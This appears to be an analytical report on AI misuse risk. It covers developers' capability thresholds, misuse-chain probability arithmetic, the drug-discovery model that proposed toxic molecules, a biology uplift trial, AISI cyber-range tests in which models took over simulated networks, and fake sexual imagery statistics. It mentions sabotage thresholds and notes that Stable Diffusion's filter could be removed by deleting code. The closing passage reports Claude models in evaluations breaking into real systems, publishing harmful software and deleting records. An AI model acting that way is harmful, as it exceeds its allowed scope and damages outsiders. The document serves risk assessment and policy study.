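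Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Then a company releases a model that can carry out the whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-protected target, which is enough to meet OpenAI's High threshold. Criminals now make 1,500 attempts a year and 3% succeed, so the model has raised the expected harm by $25 million, to $45 million a year.

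DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale". One possible comparison is California's AI safety law, SB-53, which counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than a billion dollars in damage or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. By that standard, $25 million is far too little. But if the same model led criminals to make 50,000 attempts, again with 3% succeeding, it would add $1.48 billion. (The comparison is loose, since the law counts the damage from a single incident and the formula covers a year.)

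The model has the same abilities in both cases, but the cases differ in how many criminals want to carry out this kind of attack and have whatever else they need for it. Other changes outside the model would matter too, such as how quickly the victims repair their software. Testing the model can't measure any of these.

Conversely, a model too weak to carry out any attack alone might still add a lot of harm in total by writing slightly better scam messages for hundreds of thousands of fraudsters. It would stay below OpenAI's thresholds, and it might stay below DeepMind's because that threshold covers only "high impact" cyberattacks.

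Anthropic's thresholds don't fit neatly into either group. A model crosses the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This threshold is about ability, but it is measured against a baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The sabotage threshold also depends on use. A model might cross it inside an AI company that relies on the model for most of its research and gives it access to sensitive systems, while an equally able model that only answered trivia questions would not. Anthropic starts from capability but sometimes has to consider use, and its policy lists these thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold".

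### Do the thresholds measure risk?

A capability threshold is a substitute for a measurement of risk. The company that sets it assumes that models above it are dangerous enough to need more safeguards, and that models below it are not. The assumption may be right, but the company has to give reasons for it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could do this. The company would first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Then it would choose measurable signs of danger, such as a test score, and pair each with a standard its safeguards must meet. Finally, it would use a risk model to show that each pair keeps the risk below the stated limit. A company that skips the first step still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess it from the safeguards and can't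 easily see if the company later accepts more.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

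Scores were especially low for defining how much risk a company would accept, which matters most for thresholds. Every company scored below 25%. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may be unable to show that they have set their thresholds at the right level.

These percentages need some care because the researchers scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The scoring involved judgement, and the criteria follow a risk-management framework that one of the researchers helped develop. Aviation and nuclear power have also had decades of accidents to learn from. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy and DeepMind revised its own, but DeepMind's current cyber threshold depends on the word "severe", so that criticism still applies.

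Anterola and colleagues reach a similar view by reading the thresholds themselves. They write that companies have set them ad hoc, "with limited justification". Many companies also rely on their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. This gives a company that wants to release a model quickly some room to decide that it hasn't.

DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Anthropic was therefore already estimating a risk directly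 where its threshold no longer gave a clear answer.

### Could a developer set a limit on risk instead?

If capability thresholds are only a substitute for risk thresholds, a developer could try to use a risk threshold directly, setting a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It would estimate the risk of a release and hold the model back if the estimate exceeded the limit.

Jonas Schuett and four other GovAI researchers, writing in their own names, opposed making release decisions this way in comments on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidance. They wanted the guidance to cover capability thresholds as well, and to tell developers how to estimate risk and check that the estimates are valid. Leonie Koessler and colleagues gave the main reason in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds. They argued that a limit on risk is better in principle, because risk is what people care about, but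 that nobody can yet estimate the risk from advanced AI reliably enough. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds could be used more directly.

Anterola and colleagues would like companies to express their misuse thresholds as expected harm, and their own attempt shows how hard this is. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Yet the $500 billion estimate is the best-supported number in the calculation. To judge what AI models can do, the researchers use a test in which models attack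 a simulated company network in 32 steps, though they accept that it doesn't directly measure success against real companies. They have even less evidence for the effect of different release forms, and they describe their values as illustrative.

Errors also multiply, so if each of the three numbers in the formula could be three times too low, the result could be 27 times too low. The $45 million in the earlier example could then be more than $1.2 billion, which is above California's threshold. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found so little evidence that they didn't propose a number.

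They agree with Koessler and colleagues that such calculations should help set thresholds but should not decide releases. The two groups are therefore closer than the debate about "risk or capability" suggests. But the argument for caution about these calculations also weakens capability thresholds, because someone has to decide how much ability is too much, and that decision depends on the same uncertain guesses about attackers and damage. Capability can be measured more reliably than risk can be estimated, but it is less important to know.

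How much this matters probably depends on the harm. Developers have no past cases from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a capability threshold with a generous safety margin may be the best they can do. But fraud and fake nudes happen every day, and people report some of them, so developers could at least base an initial estimate on those reports and correct it as new ones come in.

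### Where use or capability fails alone

A developer who considers only intended use can badly underestimate the risk of a capable model in a modest product. Suppose a company uses Astra to build an app that summarises film reviews. Judged by its intended use, the app poses very little risk. But someone who got past the app's instructions could ask the model for other things, and the app's safeguards might be weaker than those in OpenAI's own products. A company that considered only the intended use would have no reason to test for this.

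A developer who considers only capability risks blocking legitimate work, because most people who use a dangerous ability have good reasons. Security workers, for example, need to find flaws in software before criminals do. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to extend access through a programme for defensive work. OpenAI therefore considered intended use when deciding who could work with fewer safeguards, although it had decided that Astra needed strong ones because of its capability.

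Capability is also harder to measure than the word "threshold" implies. Ziosi and colleagues note that what an advanced model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems other people build around it. DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing for them. A model that falls just short of a threshold in a company's tests might therefore cross it a few months after release, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

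The companies' thresholds also leave out most of the harm that AI tools do today. They cover threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks outside the categories they had already chosen. An image model could be very good at making fake nudes of classmates and still cross none of the thresholds in the three policies. DeepMind and Anthropic deal with less catastrophic harms under other policies, which in Anthropic's case is a usage policy. A capability threshold written for catastrophes would not help the clothes shop judge its editor. The shop would have to look at what people already do with image models, then test whether its own could do the same.

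## What separates a toy application from a deployed harmful use?

A demonstration shows that somebody got a tool to do something at least once, usually with nobody trying to stop it. To harm people with the same ability, a misuser also has to make it work when needed, combine it with whatever else the attack requires, and get the result to a victim. A developer who sees an alarming demonstration needs to know how much of this is still missing and how easily someone could supply it.

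Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the route from tool to harm the "Misuse Chain". Someone needs the right abilities, only some of which come from AI, and then the misuse has to reach people. For example, a language model can write the text for a propaganda campaign on social media, but the campaign also needs accounts that look genuine, which the model can't create just by writing.

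A toy application usually lacks most of these seven things:

| What a harmful use needs | What a demonstration gets away with | Does a better model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One good result from many tries | Mostly |
| Fit with other tools | A person carries results from one program to the next | Increasingly, if the model can run other programs |
| Skill | Experts run the tool and spot its mistakes | Often, if the skill is knowledge or programming; much less if it is practice with the hands |
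| Materials or access | Nothing physical, or a harmless substitute | No, though it may explain what to look for |
| Scale | A handful of examples | Partly: more text, code and pictures, but not more money or equipment |
| A way to reach victims | No victims | Rarely |
| Getting past defences | Defences that are absent or switched off | Partly: it may help against software, but not against a supplier who checks customers |

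Little separates some toy applications from a harmful use. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Harvard student who in 2019 used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid health programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student admitted generating them. GPT-2 wrote badly by today's standards, but the student needed only passable text and a public form that didn't check who was filling it in. To make this a harmful use, the student would have needed little more than malicious intent.

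### Multiplying the steps

If a misuser has to complete every step of a misuse pathway, the chance of success is the product of the steps:

chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 if step 1 worked × chance of step 3 if steps 1 and 2 worked, and so on

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to model nine kinds of cyberattack. The invented numbers below illustrate the rule for a five-step pathway.

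| Chance of each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.5 | 3% |
| Five steps at 0.9 | 59% |
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 7% |
| Four steps at 1, one at 0.1 | 10% |

Someone who gets each step of a five-step task right nine times out of ten still fails at the whole task about two times in five. A video of a model doing one step well is therefore weak evidence that anyone could do the rest.

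The average number of steps a model completes in a test can be a misleading measure of how dangerous it is. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a 32-step test in which models attack a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two models released that April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, would look equally dangerous by their average of 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times.

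The words "if step 1 worked" in the formula are easy to forget. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who succeed at every step and the other half are beginners who fail at every step. Each step alone has a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the chances for five steps gives about 3%, but the true chance of completing all five is 50%, because anyone who passes the first step is an expert and will pass the rest. Estimating each step separately and then multiplying can therefore make a pathway look much safer than it is.

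Anterola and colleagues found a large discrepancy of this sort. When they multiplied estimates for the phases of an attack on a company network, they got 8.4%, but Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts, or 60%. The test fixes the route into the network, which may explain some of the difference, but treating that phase as certain would raise the product only to about 14%. Ten attempts are also very few. The researchers leave the disagreement as an open question and don't use the 8.4% in their harm totals. That seems right, and it suggests treating any such product as a rough estimate unless someone has also tested the whole chain.

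A small chance of success can still pose a serious risk if it is easy to try again. At 3% per attempt, a misuser who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that failures don't get the misuser caught and that the same obstacle doesn't block every attempt. Both assumptions often hold for a fraudster sending messages to strangers. They usually don't both hold for someone who needs a controlled material, because one suspicious order may prompt a police investigation.

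### Help with the bottleneck

In the third row of the table, the step at 0.1 is the bottleneck. A tool that raises it to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance of success by nine, from 6.6% to 59%. Making one of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance only to 7.3%, and making all four certain raises it only to 10%. The easy steps have little room to improve, so a model can be extremely good at them without making the misuser much more dangerous.

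A developer can ask where people who attempt a misuse currently get stuck, and then test whether the model helps them at those points. This is more useful than asking whether the model can help with the misuse at all, since a general-purpose model can help a little with nearly anything.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind look for the bottlenecks in cyberattacks, which they define as stages that put significant hurdles in the attacker's way. They had access to more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in attacks, along with detailed timelines of real break-ins, and they asked experts which phases of past attacks had cost the most. For each bottleneck, they propose measuring how much a model cuts the time needed, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether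 it can repeat the task against many targets.

They think the main danger is that stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled become far faster, cheaper and easier. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. The product formula leaves out how much time, money and skill each stage takes. A patient, well-funded team might have a good chance of finding the flaw either way, but a model that cut the work from months to days would bring the same attack within reach of people who would otherwise have given up.

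Murray and colleagues found some support for the idea that danger can rise suddenly once a model gets past a bottleneck. They had a language model play several cybersecurity experts and explain its risk estimates. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts wrote that the AI of late 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins, but a model able to solve every task in two standard tests probably could. This is weak evidence because it is one AI model's opinion of others. In the one scenario that human experts also judged, the humans expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did.

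Once a model has made the hardest step easy, the misuser's bottleneck moves to the next-hardest step, and a small improvement there matters more. In the example, after the weak step rises from 0.1 to 0.9, all five steps limit the result equally. A developer who found that a model helped only with unimportant steps would have to check again after other tools improved.

### More than one route

Misusers often have a choice of routes to the same step. To get into a company's network, an attacker might trick an employee or exploit a software flaw, and needs only one of these to work. If the routes fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

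chance of the step = 1 − (chance that route A fails × chance that route B fails)

Suppose the bottleneck step has only one route, with a 0.1 chance of success, and a new model opens a second with a 0.5 chance. The chance of completing the step becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 0.55, and the chance of completing the whole pathway rises from 7% to 36%. Because the model hasn't improved the old route, a developer who tested only that route would have missed the danger.

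But if misusers already had a route that worked nine times out of ten, the same new route would raise the overall chance only from 59% to 62%. By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that closes one route helps a lot if that was the only route, but very little if another still works well.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

The best-known demonstration of a dangerous capability came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases and had never thought of its work as dangerous. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. To find out, two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, had their own software, which normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, look for toxic ones instead.

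According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, AI drug discovery software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted they would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published an account of the work in 2022.

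The experiment produced only a list of molecules. The scientists felt uneasy about what they had already done and decided not to narrow the list down. They didn't work out whether anyone could make the new molecules, and they neither made nor tested any. Summaries can obscure this. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from the university where one of the co-authors worked, called the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic", though the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted.

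*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that any particular new molecule was toxic. It adds that the danger lies in this ease of redirection, whether or not those molecules are toxic. This goes a little too far, because a tool whose predictions were worthless would not produce a useful list. There is some reason to think the predictions were better than that, because the software proposed known weapons that had not been in its training data, according to the published account reproduced in Ekins's conference slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

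Experts disagreed about how much the list mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought regulating the software might be premature without evidence that it could really help people develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the speed of the search could still help someone make weapons faster.

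Under the bottleneck argument, both could be right. Choosing a molecule is one step, and it may not be the hard one, since some chemical weapons are already public knowledge. A longer list of candidates is almost useless to a group that can't make or use such a weapon, but it might save real time for a group that already has the laboratory, materials and experience. The experiment couldn't show how many groups of either kind exist.

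The researchers were alarmed anyway, more because of the steps around the model than because of the molecules. They had used public data and software much like what anyone can download, and many other companies use similar tools. They had also spent decades in the field without considering misuse. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. One of the later steps also looked less secure than an outsider might expect. According to the King's College London summary, they warned that many companies make molecules to order, with few checks to stop a customer from ordering a new and extremely toxic one. How hard it would be to turn their list into a weapon therefore depended partly on other people's controls, which the researchers considered weak.

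They were also careful about what they published. According to Ekins's slides, they removed some details themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months. In the slides, Ekins looks back and asks whether they should have done the work at all.

Anderljung and Hazell use the case to argue for restrictions on the model. A developer could offer drug-discovery software only through an online interface, block results above a certain predicted toxicity, and make exceptions for approved researchers. But they think measures outside AI probably matter more, such as having companies screen orders and controlling the materials. If the later steps are the bottleneck, a little extra protection does the most good there.

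### Why the clothes editor is different

Going from a demonstration of the clothes editor to harming someone takes no laboratory work or materials. The teenager already has his classmate's photo and a group chat where he can share the edited version. The tool doesn't have to be reliable, because he can throw away nine bad pictures and share the tenth. It doesn't have to work at scale either, because one picture is enough to cause harm.

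The picture can do harm even if it fools no one. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the tools behind fake intimate images, notes that people share such images even though they often carry a watermark, a label saying that AI made them, or a caption saying that they don't show the real person. A safeguard that only marks the editor's pictures as artificial would help against deception but do little for the classmate.

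With invented numbers, he might have a 95% chance of having a suitable photo, a 90% chance of getting the picture from an unprotected editor, and a 99% chance of being able to share it. Multiplied together, these give him about an 85% chance of succeeding at all three steps. The shop can influence only the second. If it builds an editor that can add only garments from its catalogue, includes a good filter, and so cuts the chance at that step to 2%, his overall chance falls to about 2%.

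A better model may improve a step that wasn't holding anyone back in the toxic molecule case, but making the picture was the only hard step in the case of the classmate's photo, and a capable model removes it. The chemical case is far worse if someone completes the pathway, but a developer can't judge how close someone is to causing harm by how severe the harm would be.

The teenager can also go elsewhere. If another website would make the picture nine times out of ten, he has about a 90% chance of getting it even if the shop's filter is excellent. The shop still has good reasons not to make the picture itself, but the risk its editor adds depends on what other tools are already available.

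### How the distance shrinks after release

A developer judges a tool at release, but other people keep adding to it afterwards and can quickly supply what it lacked. For example, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* counts more than 200 services that package openly published image models for people with no technical skill.

Packaging like this means that no one else needs the technical skill to run the model. Suppose that one in a hundred people who want such a picture could install and run an image model, while 95 in a hundred could use a website. The first person to build the website multiplies the number of people able to misuse the model by 95 without changing the model.

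Sharing sites have a similar effect, because a misuser may no longer have to adapt a model to a particular victim if somebody else has already done it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted just under 15 million downloads since late 2022 of image models altered to depict real people, including Instagram users without large followings. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, since one copy can make any number of pictures or none. The count also leaves out models that people keep or share privately.

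The tools are also easy to find. Ding and colleagues quote a letter complaining that searches for "undress apps" return direct links and lists ranking the best ones, without a warning. The makers of these apps also advertise on large social networks and distribute them through app stores. A small developer with a harmful product can therefore reach an audience that other companies spent years building.

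Safeguards can be removed just as easily when the developer has given the model away. Anderljung and Hazell point out that anyone could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code, so "getting past defences" took very little effort for a misuser who could edit a file.

Falling cost matters most for harms that depend on many attempts. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words of text in early 2023. At that price, generating a million different 100-word messages would have cost about $270. A fraudster would no longer have needed a team of writers, but would still have needed addresses, accounts and a way to collect money.

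AI agents can shorten several steps at once because they run other programs and act on the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November 2025, a state-sponsored group was using AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. In the five-step example, an agent that raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.9 makes overall success 19 times as likely, even though it less than doubles the chance at any single step. A developer who tests an agent on one step at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that it gives only modest help.

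Some barriers between a toy application and a deployed harmful use last longer than others. Once somebody has written an interface or connected two programs, everyone else can copy the work, so a developer shouldn't count on missing software to keep people safe for long. Materials, practical experience and suppliers' checks remain barriers for longer, because each new misuser has to deal with them again. For the clothes editor, almost all the barriers are software.

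Defenders can also widen the gap between a toy application and a deployed harmful use. Partly because of the student's 1,001 comments, the US government's website for public comments added tests meant to tell people from programs. Software companies can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws and repair them first. Whether they succeed depends on how soon they get the tool and how quickly their customers install the repairs, so a developer can change the risk without changing the model by choosing who gets access first.

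## How wide has the gap between demonstration and harm proved to be?

So far, the gap between demonstration and harm looks wide in biology, much narrower in computer crime, and almost absent for fake sexual images. Researchers have measured parts of it by watching beginners attempt laboratory work with and without AI models, and by letting AI agents attack simulated company networks. For fake sexual images, the evidence comes from counts of abuse reports.

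### Biology: written tests and laboratory work

The best AI models outscore human experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

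A written test leaves out the practical work. Most earlier studies with human participants also asked them only to find information or write plans, and the few in a real laboratory were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

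The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the web and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the web. Both groups had the same four-hour introduction to AI models beforehand.

The tasks were modelled on building a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

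Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as the number of people who would complete the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus), and very few did.

| Measure | With AI models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
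| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the completion rate. They were also too optimistic about the group without AI, so they had misjudged how hard the work was as well as how much the models would help.

The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the cell task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a beginner with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. If 20 in 100 beginners would succeed using the web alone, about 28 would succeed with AI. But the estimate is very uncertain, and anything from 15 to 52 would fit the data. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker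 evidence than the measure they had registered.

With only nine successes, the trial can't show that the models made no difference. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is better evidence against a dramatic effect, since most beginners who used the models of mid-2025 for eight weeks didn't become competent laboratory workers.

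Some of the difficulty came from the models, which gave usable step-by-step instructions for the cell task but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have spotted these mistakes, but a beginner often can't tell when a confident answer is wrong.

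How participants used the models also mattered. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although judging whether cells look healthy is a visual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos can show manual techniques. By the end of the trial, the AI group had lost some confidence in AI, while the group without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

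The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of carrying their own results from one to the next. But they worked fixed hours and had little training in using AI, so a determined group might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also tested only beginners, and trained biologists might gain more because they can check a model's answers. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

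### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

In computer attacks, the model can do the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests this on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". Anterola and colleagues collected scores from a 32-step range that AISI built. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the task, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anterola and colleagues reported six out of ten for the same model in July. The two results may be consistent, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

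The range had no defenders and few defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against good defences, so it built harder ranges.

The hardest of these simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

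*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The typical run took longer than the five hours in that title. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Nobody guided the models, and they worked out new techniques.

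Several things made the range easier to attack than a real company's network. Its computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and someone at a real company might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. AISI had turned off one of the network's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the network's setup let the models skip some of the outer defences. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

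Other differences from a real network could have made the simulated attack either easier or harder. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and no forgotten old machines. Cloud services might have made the attack harder, but careless users and old machines often give attackers a way in. AISI also thought a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

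The earlier objection that a model good at single steps might be unable to connect them is now much weaker, because a model can carry out a long attack by itself, at least when nobody is monitoring the network. A criminal also has to choose a victim, avoid the network's defenders and make money from the break-in, none of which the range tested. The biology trial measured how much models helped beginners in a laboratory, but AISI didn't make the equivalent measurement for human attackers.

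### Attacks on real organisations

The evidence of real attacks changed during November 2026. At the start of the month, the head of the NCSC warned that Britain faced a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. AI was helping people find huge numbers of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used those flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

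Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers took existing programs that security workers had designed to test defences and ran them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. One of these programs was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

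The NCSC judged that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the programs gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. But it also called the effect "an uplift in capability", which is consistent with the first judgement if uplift includes speed and cost. The programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run against many targets.

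Suppose a skilled criminal needs a week to break into a small firm, values that week at $3,000, and earns $1,000 from the average break-in. He would leave small firms alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, he makes $800 each time and can attack dozens of firms at once. Small firms become worth attacking, even though the attack is no cleverer than before.

A developer who looks only for new kinds of attack would miss this. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, covers new kinds of attack and the discovery of unknown flaws, but the attackers in the NCSC's report needed neither. Measuring how much time a model saves on ordinary attacks, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose, would be more likely to catch it.

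The attacks used nothing new, which is better news for defenders. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also "noisy", leaving plenty of signs for a defender to notice, though the agency warns that later programs may be quieter. This won't help an organisation that neglects its security, because an agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

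The phrase "marked rise" gives no figure, so it is hard to know how large the change was. The NCSC depends partly on organisations noticing and reporting attacks, so it will tend to hear about the ones that are easier to notice. Some of the attackers may also have been active already and switched to AI, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks overall. The biology trial had a comparison group to deal with this kind of problem, but Britain can't be compared with an otherwise identical country where criminals have no AI.

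The NCSC's judgement that the attacks weren't novel also covers only one autumn. The attackers were using cheap models against known weaknesses, while AISI was testing some of the most capable models. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC followed with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Part of the gap between performance on the ranges and real attacks may close once criminals can get models as good as those AISI tested.

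### Fake sexual images

Fake nudes became a form of abuse almost as soon as hobbyists began making them, because those who swapped faces in 2017 were already depicting real women.

The best counts of the abuse since then are of material depicting children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The charity placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*.

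Other counts rose much more slowly. Reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put the total number of realistic AI images and videos at 8,029 in 2025, only 14% more than the year before. If that total includes the videos, as it seems to, still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

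People probably did not make fewer fake images. One report can lead analysts to a single picture or to a collection of thousands, so the yearly total depends heavily on which collections they happen to find. The jump in videos is too large to explain this way, and it came as AI video tools were improving. In 2025, AI-generated material appeared in only about one in 640 of the charity's 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse images.

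Reports from children about images of themselves are closer to the case of the teenager and his classmate. Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which is run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the rate more than doubled, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI, and part of the increase may be due to more children having heard of the service.

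None of these figures cover adult women, who are the usual targets of "undressing" apps, and they miss most pictures that stay in a private group chat. Bengio and colleagues found that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The evidence shows that the demonstrations turned into widespread harm, but not how many people have been victims.

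### When a test becomes a real break-in

In 2026, some cybersecurity tests harmed outsiders although nobody had tried to misuse a model. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth.

According to Anthropic's longer assessment, from September, an outside company had built the tests, which asked the models to find a piece of secret information on a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, a model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, then copied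 user data and deleted records.

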